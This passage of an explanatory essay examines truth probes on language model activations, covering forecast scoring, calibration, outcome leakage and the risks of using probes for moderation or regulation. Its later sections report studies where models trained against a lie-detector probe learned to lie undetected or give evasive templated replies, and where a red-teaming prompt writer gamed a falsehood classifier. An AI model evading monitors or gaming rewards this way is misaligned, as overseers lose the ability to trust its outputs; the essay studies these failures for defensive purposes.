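|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | indeterminate | indeterminate | was indeterminate |
| Thomason | neither | true | was true, with the 2007 addition |
| Ockham | true or false, but unknown | true | was true |
| Peirce, according to Prior | false | false | was false |
| MacFarlane | neither | true | true, as assessed now |

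None of these labels would help someone decide whether to take an umbrella. Four of the five views give the same label to a forecast of 1 mm of rain as to a forecast of 500 mm, and on Ockham's view nobody knows either label. A degree of belief is more useful, because someone who thinks rain is 90% likely should take an umbrella whichever view they hold. But it can't follow Field's rule for vague claims, which equates belief in a claim with the probability that it is definitely true. If the future is open, neither rain nor a dry day is definitely true yet, so belief in each would be 0.

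### Three targets for a score

A probe's score for a forecast could represent the eventual outcome, the event's probability given current evidence, or the chance that the model's own answer will prove correct. Suppose at least 1 mm of rain has fallen in Riga on 1 June in 30% of past years, and there is no better evidence.

| Target | Right score for the claim about Riga | When a label is available |
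|---|---|---|
| The eventual outcome | 1 or 0 | 2 June 2030 |
| The probability on the evidence now | 0.3 | now, from weather records |
| Whether the model's answer will prove correct | 0.7 if it answers "no", 0.3 if it answers "yes" | 2 June 2030 |

Confusing the chance that the model's answer is correct with the chance that the event will happen could lead to serious errors. Suppose the model answers "no" when asked whether it will rain, and a probe for correctness gives 0.7. The corresponding chance of rain is 0.3, which is 1 minus the score. With an open-ended question, such as who will win an election, a score of 0.4 for the model's answer doesn't show how the other 0.6 is divided among the remaining candidates.

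The first two targets are more closely related than they look, because a probe can learn probabilities from outcomes. Suppose 100 resolved forecasts have very similar activations and 30 of them came true. If the probe gives them all a score of p, the average logistic-regression loss is

−0.3 log p − 0.7 log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p = 0.3. Easy facts don't teach a probe this. Statements about cities that look alike to a good probe nearly always have the same label, so training pushes their scores towards 0 or 1.

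The third target depends on the model. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, before a model had written anything, whether it would solve a maths or coding problem. For problems from a school maths competition, they also trained probes to predict how hard students had found each one. The two signals differed, and the model's success was harder to predict, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.64, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty.

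Unlike a wrong answer in maths, a wrong forecast may be bad luck rather than a mistake. A forecaster who always picks a favourite with a 70% chance will be wrong 30% of the time, and no probe could use the evidence available beforehand to predict which picks will be wrong.

### Why yes or no is the wrong output

The Brier score is a standard way to grade forecasts. When a forecaster gives an event a probability of q, the penalty is (q − 1)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. Suppose the event has a 70% chance of happening, as a dry day does in the example.

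| Probability given | Cost if it happens | Cost if it doesn't | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | about 0.27 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

A flat "yes" has a higher average cost than 0.5, even though "yes" is the better guess. In general, if the true chance is p, the average cost of saying q is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

No forecaster can avoid the first term, which is 0.21 here. The second is the penalty for giving the wrong probability, and it is smallest when q equals p. For any event with a chance between 25% and 75%, both "yes" and "no" score worse on average than a forecast of 0.5.

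This matters for truth probes because their scores often bunch near 0 and 1. A probe that gave 0.95 to every event with a 70% chance would favor the more likely outcome each time but still score worse than one that gave them all 0.5.

### Probes on AI forecasters

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, July 2026) reports experiments with Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B with extra training in forecasting. The questions come from OpenForesight, a dataset about news events, and most prompts include five news articles. The model has to reason about the question, answer in a few words and state the probability that its answer is correct.

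One test question asks which court will hold the first hearing for a rapper charged with a terror offence. Another asks which stadium will host the second leg of a football tie between Rangers and Club Brugge. The organisers may well have already chosen the stadium, so a model can be uncertain about a forecasting question even when the answer has been decided.

The forecaster was overconfident, with an average stated confidence of about 50% but an accuracy of about 37%. Another language model labelled its answers to thousands of resolved questions as correct or incorrect, and Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on these labelled answers. The probes pooled activations from the whole prompt and the reasoning instead of using only the last token. The simplest kind averaged the activations, a second gave some tokens more weight than others, and a third, the covariance probe, measured which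 features of the activations varied together from token to token. The covariance probe at layer 21 worked best.

They measured calibration by sorting forecasts into bins by confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with the share of correct answers in it:

calibration error = Σ (share of forecasts in the bin) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose 60 forecasts have a confidence of 0.9 and 70% are right, while 40 have a confidence of 0.3 and 30% are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12, where zero is perfect. The table includes two sets of questions from news outlets that the probe wasn't trained on, and two general-purpose models, each with its own probe.

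| Model and questions | Calibration error of the probe | Calibration error of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, OpenForesight test questions | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, Sky Sports | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, Al Jazeera | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, OpenForesight test questions | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, OpenForesight test questions | 0.102 | 0.255 |

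The probes were better calibrated in every case. But a probe can have a low calibration error without distinguishing good forecasts from bad ones. One that gave every answer from the first model a score of 0.37, for example, would have an error near zero. On the OpenForesight test questions, the probe ranked the forecaster's answers no better than the forecaster's stated confidence did, with an AUROC of about 0.76 for both.

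So for that model the probe mainly corrected the scale, which a lookup table might do just as well. The model was right 70% of the time when its stated confidence was about 0.93, so the table could replace 0.93 with 0.70. The comparison for forecasts used the uncorrected stated confidence. In a separate test on maths, Sarfati and colleagues did correct one model's stated confidence. The corrected confidence had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), but the probe still ranked answers better.

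The probes had a clearer advantage in the general-purpose models, where their AUROC was 0.77 and 0.78, against 0.67 and 0.69 for stated confidence. Some of that advantage could have come from answers or probabilities that the models had drafted in their reasoning. When the team removed those cases, the advantage remained in GLM-4.5-Air but was no longer statistically clear in GLM-4.7-Flash.

### Removing evidence and skipping the reasoning

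Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the forecaster's written reasoning reflected the evidence it used. They removed one article at a time from 354 prompts and measured how much the stated probability and the reasoning changed. In 460 cases, the probability changed by more than 0.05. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs of the same prompt.

The probe's score followed the forecasts more closely than the reasoning did. Changes in the stated probability had a rank correlation of 0.57 with changes in the probe's score and 0.22 with changes in the reasoning. The 0.57 comes from a larger set of cases, which included prompts with a misleading article added. The probe's score and the stated probability moved in the same direction 84% of the time, and 79% of the time in the 107 cases where the reasoning hadn't changed.

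The team's name for the probe, "lie detector", is too strong. The probe predicts whether an answer is correct, and a model that leaves an influential article out of its reasoning isn't necessarily lying. The measure of reasoning was also crude. It compared words and characters, so it could miss a small edit that changes an argument completely. When the researchers planted a misleading article instead, the model adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81% of 489 questions, and adopted it without mentioning it on only 2.5%.

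These experiments measured confidence in whatever answer the model gave. If removing an article made the model switch from one predicted winner to another with the same confidence, the stated probability wouldn't change, but a probe for the probability of a particular event should respond strongly.

In another experiment, the team gave a 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster an empty reasoning section, so it had to answer immediately. On the main test set, this forced answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning on 67% of questions, and the stated confidence hardly changed. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. On two sets of Al Jazeera questions, the answers matched 64% and 56% of the time. The forecasts were therefore largely fixed before the reasoning began, although a third or more of the answers changed.

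Results from probes on the 8B forecaster are consistent with this, since the probes already had an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt. Reasoning may matter more in other subjects. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high, its accuracy on maths rose from 87% to 92%, but the AUROC of a linear probe applied before the model began generating fell from 0.78 to 0.64.

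### Would a truth direction from easy facts work on forecasts?

We shouldn't assume that a score of 0.7 from an ordinary truth probe means a 70% chance of rain until we have results from testing such a probe on forecasts. Sarfati and colleagues trained their probes on resolved forecasts to predict whether the model's answer was correct. They didn't take a truth direction from statements like "Riga is in Latvia" and apply it to claims about the future. The main studies of truth directions don't settle the question either. Ying and colleagues compared five kinds of truth, none of them forecasts. Someone may have run that test elsewhere.

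One likely problem is that forecasts contain words like "will" and dates beyond the model's training data. If these shift every forecast's activation by the same vector, the probe's probabilities change but its ranking of the forecasts doesn't. For example, a shift of 2.1 before the sigmoid turns a score of 0.70 into 0.95. For an event with a 70% chance, this worsens the average Brier score from 0.21 to about 0.27.

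A good test would therefore check more than the ranking. A researcher could fit a probe to easy facts, score several hundred dated claims before the events, and compare the probe's Brier score with those of the model's stated probabilities and of simple historical frequencies. Two more claims would help to interpret the results, along with the earlier comparison between 1 mm and 500 mm of rain. "1 June 2030 will be a Saturday" should score close to 1, because the calendar already settles it. If it scores like the rain forecast, the probe may be reacting to the future tense. "At least 1 mm of rain fell in Riga on 1 June 1930" is also settled, but the model probably hasn't learned the answer. If the activations for this claim look just like those for the 2030 rain forecast, the model may represent both as unknown, without representing the forecast as still open.

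A probe that separates past events from future ones could help with the last comparison, but it might instead be detecting how recently the model learned about an event, or whether it learned about it at all, because models learn about news events in roughly the order they happen. *Fresh in memory* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned in six stages, with new information at each stage. Linear probes could tell with over 90% accuracy whether the model had learned about something in the first stage or the last, even for names the probes hadn't encountered.

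### When the outcome leaks

Researchers usually test forecasting on events that have already happened, so they don't have to wait for the outcome. The test works only if the model has no information about that outcome. If its training data included a report of the weather in Riga on the day being forecast, the "forecast" is a remembered fact, and an ordinary truth probe might do very well on it.

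A few leaked outcomes can make a useless probe look good. Suppose a model remembers the answers to 20% of the questions and is right about 25% of the rest. A probe gives high scores to the remembered answers and random lower scores to all the others, so it has no ability to judge real forecasts. Half of the correct answers are remembered ones, which always outrank the wrong answers. The other half outrank them only half the time. The AUROC is therefore

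0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

which is close to what Sarfati and colleagues found for the real forecaster. That doesn't mean their result came from leaked outcomes. The forecaster's answers changed with the articles in the prompt, which suggests that it was using evidence. But an AUROC of 0.76 can't rule out leakage by itself.

Checking a model's release date isn't enough to rule out that it saw the outcome in training, either. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test for finding where a model's knowledge ends, showed that training data often stop well before the release date and that many models have several partial cut-offs from different phases of training. A model might therefore know little about most events in a given month but a lot about some. The two OpenForesight questions about the court and the stadium resolved in June and August 2025, so they are safe only for models whose training data contain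 nothing from after those dates. The leakage controls that Sarfati and colleagues report for the GLM models deal with answers and probabilities in the reasoning, which is a different problem.

The articles in the prompt are another possible source. The 8B forecaster was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't. Sarfati and colleagues interpret this as good use of evidence. It often would be, because an article that lists the likely winners usually includes the actual one. But an article that revealed the result would produce the same pattern, so it matters whether each article was published before the event.

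The safest approach is to store the model, the prompt and the probe's scores before the event happens. Testing the claim about Riga in 2030 this way is slow, but a researcher could use claims about tomorrow's weather in several hundred cities and have the labels within two days.

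## What could go wrong if truth probes were used on real text?

A newspaper page or a chatbot's answer can mix easy facts, disputed claims, vague descriptions, moral judgments and forecasts. A two-way truth probe would score them all on one scale, so it would flag some sentences as false that aren't, and people might take a score for the answer to an open question. If developers rewarded a model for good scores, the model could learn to fool the probe. Most of these risks are still hypothetical, because the activation probes that companies are known to use detect misuse, not falsehood.

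### Who uses activation probes?

Google DeepMind runs probes on user-facing versions of Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that the model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe itself. Their preferred probe was about as accurate as asking a language model to read each prompt, and it used less than a ten-thousandth of the computation.

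Other companies have also monitored their models' internal activity. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was deploying probes on Claude to flag potential misuse in real time. OpenAI ran activation classifiers for sensitive subjects on two of its GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. These classifiers can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it.

Truth probes still seem to be confined to research. Researchers have tested them as lie detectors, as training rewards and for steering, and could in principle use them for fact-checking and moderation. Steering has had mixed results. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad could make a model more or less likely to choose the right word, but correcting a wrong answer is harder. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) pushed the activations of seven models along a probe's hallucination direction and corrected no hallucinations. In every model above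 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its output also detected hallucinations better than the probe did. The probe's advantage was that it could flag a likely hallucination before the model had written anything.

The work on Gemini also shows that a probe's error rate can change greatly on text unlike its test set. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 14% of attacks in short prompts but 99% in very long ones, where averaging in so much harmless code weakened the signal. Kramár and colleagues did better with probes that use the highest score in any short stretch of text, but one probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens flagged 82% of harmless long prompts as attacks.

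A truth probe for newspaper articles would have the same problem. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of true sentences, and an editor holds back any article with a flagged sentence. If the errors are independent, an article of 40 true sentences has an 87% chance of being held back (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). If the editor goes by the average score instead, one false sentence among 40 will hardly change it.

### How many flagged sentences would be false?

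In CommonClaim, 60% of sentences are true, 22% are false and 18% are neither, so it can give a rough idea of how a two-way probe would handle mixed text. Suppose the probe scores 10,000 sentences in these proportions, gets 95% of the true and false ones right, and splits the neither sentences evenly between the two labels. It would mislabel 410 of the true and false sentences, and it would label 900 of the neither sentences true and 900 false.

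| Label | Sentences | Flagged as false |
|---|---|---|
| true | 6,000 | 300 |
| false | 2,200 | 2,090 |
| neither | 1,800 | 900 |
| total | 10,000 | 3,290 |

Only 2,090 of the 3,290 flagged sentences, or 64%, are false. A developer who had tested the probe on the first two groups alone would have expected 2,090 out of 2,390, or 87%.

The even split is a guess. Some of the probes that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested classified nearly all statements about invented cities as true, and others classified nearly all of them as false. If the probe flagged none of the third group, 87% of its flags would be right. If it flagged the whole group, 50% would be right.

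The proportion of falsehoods matters even more. Casper and colleagues got their sentences by asking GPT-3 for weird and counterintuitive facts, so ordinary text may well contain a smaller share of false ones. In a text with 8,000 true sentences, 200 false ones and 1,800 that are neither, the same probe would flag 1,490, and only 13% of those would be false.

Flags in the third group would be different kinds of mistakes. Flagging an opinion as false makes little sense, but the group also includes little-known truths, such as "The blue whale is the largest animal to have ever lived on Earth", and flagging one of those would be an ordinary factual error.

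The obvious remedy is to add a third class for the "neither" sentences. Suppose a three-way probe sets aside 80% of them and, by mistake, 5% of the others, then treats the rest as before. It would flag about 2,450 sentences, 81% of them false. Someone would still have to decide what to do with the 1,850 it set aside.

An 80% success rate may be optimistic. The three-way probe described earlier learned its third class from invented names, and nobody has shown that it responds to opinions. When Casper and colleagues trained text classifiers on all three CommonClaim labels, the classifiers recognised only 19% of the held-out "neither" sentences. A probe might do better, but it would learn from the same messy examples, since the contractors rarely agreed on that label.

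Letting the probe abstain is simpler. Kramár and colleagues trust the probe when its score falls outside two cut-offs and pass the prompts in between to a language model. Passing on 8% of prompts gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide. For a truth probe, this would help only if the difficult sentences scored between the cut-offs. The methods that Canavan and colleagues tested were often about as confident on normative claims as on maths, so a claim about gun rights could easily receive an extreme score and never reach the language model.

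### What happens when the score becomes a reward?

A probe's errors matter more when a model is trained to exploit them. An early example is the 2023 red-teaming experiment for which Casper and colleagues built CommonClaim. They trained a small language model to write prompts that would make GPT-3 output falsehoods, and rewarded it when a classifier rated GPT-3's reply as very likely false. The classifiers read text rather than activations, but a model could exploit a probe used as a reward in the same way.

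For comparison, they also used a classifier trained on CREAK, a dataset of about 11,500 claims labelled true or false, with no third label. This classifier called 61% of GPT-3's ordinary statements false, already far too many. After the prompt writer had been rewarded for finding "false" replies, the classifier called 95% of the replies false. But the replies had no apparent tendency to be false. They were mostly toxic or nonsensical, and included descriptions of violent events that made no checkable claim.

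With the three-label CommonClaim classifier, the share of replies it labeled false rose from 30% to 74%, and the prompts shifted to Republicans, Democrats, Obama and Russia. Casper and colleagues considered this a success because the replies mentioned subjects common in political misinformation. They credit the "neither" label with making the classifier harder to exploit.

The label can't be the whole explanation. When another three-label classifier was trained on labels from ChatGPT, the prompt writer again produced toxic text, or strings that looked like computer code. The political replies are also hard to read as false claims. One refers to a "President Donald Trudeau", and several are fragments with no clear meaning. The sentences labelled false in CommonClaim included almost nothing about politics, so the classifier may have treated political language as false because it was unfamiliar,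 which would be a serious fault in a tool for checking political claims.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) ran a much larger test with a real activation probe. They wrote 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the deceptive reply tells the company's finance chief that nothing unusual has happened. They trained a logistic-regression probe on 5% of the data and used it to help label the rest. An undetected lie scored 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1.

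If the probe catches a share t of lies, a model that lies at random can expect

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

points per lie. This beats the single point for honesty only if t is below one third. Yet with GRPO, a method in which the model writes several answers and learns from their scores, models lied more than 85% of the time even when the probe caught well over half of the lies in the original data. They must have learned which lies would escape. When the probe caught more than about 90% of lies, GRPO generally produced honest models.

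Two other choices made a large difference. With DPO, which trains the model on ready-made pairs of answers instead of its own attempts, fewer than 25% of answers were deceptive at realistic detection rates. A strong penalty for drifting from an honest starting model also helped. With a weak penalty, the GRPO models learned to give vague, templated replies that began "Initial reports suggest" and evaded the probe about 90% of the time.

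Cundy and Gleave always applied the probe to the original model's activations, not to those of the model being trained. The trained model therefore couldn't evade the probe by changing its own activations, only by producing text that the probe didn't flag when the original model processed it.

The study recommends using a probe that catches more than 90% of lies, training on ready-made answers, keeping the trained model close to an honest one, and leaving a second detector out of training to check for evasion. Developers can't apply the first recommendation to disputed claims, because measuring the share of lies caught requires labels showing which claims are lies. This problem didn't arise in the study because all the lies contradicted something earlier in the conversation.

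Rewards from probes can also do good. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used them to reduce hallucinations in Google's Gemma 3 12B. One set of probes flagged doubtful claims in the model's answers, and the model chose whether to keep, retract or correct each one. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and the model learned from those scores. With the probes still running alongside it, the trained model hallucinated 58% less than the original. Only 10 percentage points of this reduction came from the model making fewer errors initially, while 35 came from inserting corrections as the model wrote, which improved the rest of the answer, and 13 came from the corrections themselves.

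Prasad and colleagues trained their probes to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked claims by searching the web. Scoring a correction with a probe cost about a ninetieth as much as scoring it with Gemini. Training probes to imitate a search-based checker makes sense for dates and names, since a search will usually find the right answer. For a contested claim, such as one about the minimum wage, a probe trained this way would reward the model for agreeing with whatever the search found.

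### Settling the meaning of a word

Many claims have no single truth value until someone decides what a word means. The CommonClaim instructions classify "Rice is a healthier grain than wheat" as neither true nor false because "healthier" is too imprecise. A probe would still score the claim, and readers couldn't tell from the score whether "healthier" meant more fibre, more vitamins or a smaller effect on blood sugar.

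When a language model chooses one of several possible meanings in an answer, Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it ambiguity collapse. They accept that a model often has to do this to be useful, and that people and institutions do it too. But they think it is riskier in language models because one model can impose the same choice on very many people, its answers look final, and there is usually no procedure for appealing them.

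One example is an American insurance case that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked a chatbot, and its answer was yes, though other prompts produced the opposite answer. A judge would normally compare the possible definitions and give reasons that later courts could examine. A probe would give only a number, without even the explanation a chatbot offers, so readers would have even less reasoning to challenge.

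The choice of what a word means can also spread to later research. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that when social scientists use a model to label posts as "toxic", the model's reading of the word becomes part of the dataset, and later researchers treat it as the truth. Probes would need so little compute that researchers could label millions of sentences this way.

The best remedy is probably to score several precise versions of a claim and report each score separately. A reader could then see that a claim about rice holds for one meaning of "healthier" but not another. Someone would have to work out those meanings first.

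An option that takes less work comes from content moderation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a system in which a model judges each post against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the post to a person as a borderline case. A developer could run a probe on several wordings of a sentence in the same way. But the scores might differ for reasons unrelated to ambiguity, since moral probes have given quite different results for paraphrases of the same scenario. The developer should try the method on easy facts first. If the scores for paraphrases of "Riga is in Latvia" vary just as much, the variation isn't a sign that a sentence is ambiguous.

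### Presenting one side's view as a reading of truth

A probe that leans towards one political side could do more harm than a biased commentator, because people might believe it measures truth directly. This lean might not show up in the probe's overall accuracy. Suppose a social network hides posts that its probe scores as false, and each side has written 1,000 true posts. If the probe wrongly flags 2% of the left's true posts and 8% of the right's, it is 95% accurate on true posts overall, but the network hides 80 of the right's true posts and only 20 of the left's.

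An audit should therefore report errors separately for each side, using settled facts that each side tends to resist. Disputed claims have no agreed answers against which to count errors, but an auditor could compare scores for opposing claims, such as "Raising the minimum wage reduces employment" and "Raising the minimum wage doesn't reduce employment". A large gap would need an explanation, but the auditor shouldn't require equal scores for every pair, because a good probe should score "The climate is warming" higher than "The climate isn't warming".

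Testing across personas is another useful check, since a political persona can change a probe's output on controversial claims. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) applies eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception to a dataset in which personas contradict the facts. Such a test has to include controversial claims, because easy facts alone would not have revealed most of the shift that Kozlowski and colleagues found.

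Someone checking newspaper articles could avoid part of this problem by always running the model with the same prompt, but the results would still reflect any lean the model has under that prompt. A company monitoring its own chatbot has less control, because users can ask the chatbot to play a character at any time. Kozlowski and colleagues think a classifier that works across contexts may be possible, but its scores could be consistent and still be wrong.

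### Who would write the answer key?

If a regulator required AI systems to be truthful, someone would have to decide which claims count as true. *Truthful AI* (Owain Evans and colleagues, 2021) proposes truthfulness standards under which AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning falsehoods they could reasonably have been expected to avoid, and institutions should evaluate the systems before and after release. The paper also warns that political interests could capture those institutions and use them for censorship or propaganda.

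The negligence standard works better for some claims than for others. Stating that Riga is in Peru is clearly negligent. Negligence is much harder to define for claims about the minimum wage, and an evaluator would have to take a moral position before grading "Eating meat is wrong."

Governments have started to include truthfulness in their rules. In July 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the order as issued, models should acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, which is sensible for disputed claims. But the order also named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, so its definition of neutrality favours one side of a contested subject. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that Trump's orders on AI bias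 reflect a fear that models will favour some groups' outlook over others'.

A probe would make an official definition easy to enforce, though the order doesn't mention probes. A government could label a few thousand statements, train a probe on them and require models to score well on it. The label for "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" would depend on which government chose it. Publishing the labels would let outsiders find and challenge such choices, though it wouldn't settle who is right.

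A more modest policy would report every score as "what this model represents" instead of "what is true". This is more honest and would discourage people from treating a score as a verdict, but it may still claim too much. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that a probe trained only on prompts that call for truthful answers may be detecting whichever answer a prompt calls for rather than the true one.

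When yes-no prompts call for a lie, the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1, so a score of 0.1 for truth means a score of 0.9 for the prescribed answer. *The Truth Was Never Gone* found that another linear probe could still recover the true answer in such cases.

The true answer and the expected one would be especially hard to tell apart in a model trained to give officially approved answers. Separating them takes further tests in which the two answers differ, and careful wording of the report can't substitute for those tests.

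### The case for using probes anyway

The alternatives to probes have many of the same faults. Canavan and colleagues found that prompting a model could also produce answers that followed political leaning or were overconfident on normative claims. Human fact-checkers are more careful, but they can't read everything, whereas a probe can do so for very little money.

Probes are also useful alongside other tools because they tend to make different mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested linear probes on Claude Sonnet 4 as a defence against attempts to obtain information about weapons of mass destruction. A probe and a separate classifier made more independent errors than two separate classifiers did. Two detectors that each miss 20% of attacks would together miss only 4% if their errors were completely independent, but still 20% if they always missed the same attacks. Combining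 probes with other tools could also help detect falsehoods, but that would need its own test.

The case for using truth probes is strongest for settled facts that a model has learned but doesn't state. The probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested on censored Chinese models were very good at detecting clearly false answers, at least in the larger models. A developer could use such a probe to find subjects on which a model deceives its users, then check the model's answers against ordinary sources. An occasional false alarm would waste only a little time.

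The flags in the base-rate example are also more useful if people treat them as suggestions. In the original pile of 10,000 sentences, 22% are false, compared with 64% of the flagged ones, so a fact-checker who starts with the flagged sentences will find falsehoods almost three times as fast. In the version with only 200 false sentences, the rate rises from 2% to 13%, a larger relative improvement. The fact-checker should also read a random sample of the unflagged sentences. Otherwise, if the probe leans to one side, the other side's claims will get most of the scrutiny and nobody will notice.

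A publisher who printed the same flags beside the sentences, with the word "false", would mislabel 1,200 of them.
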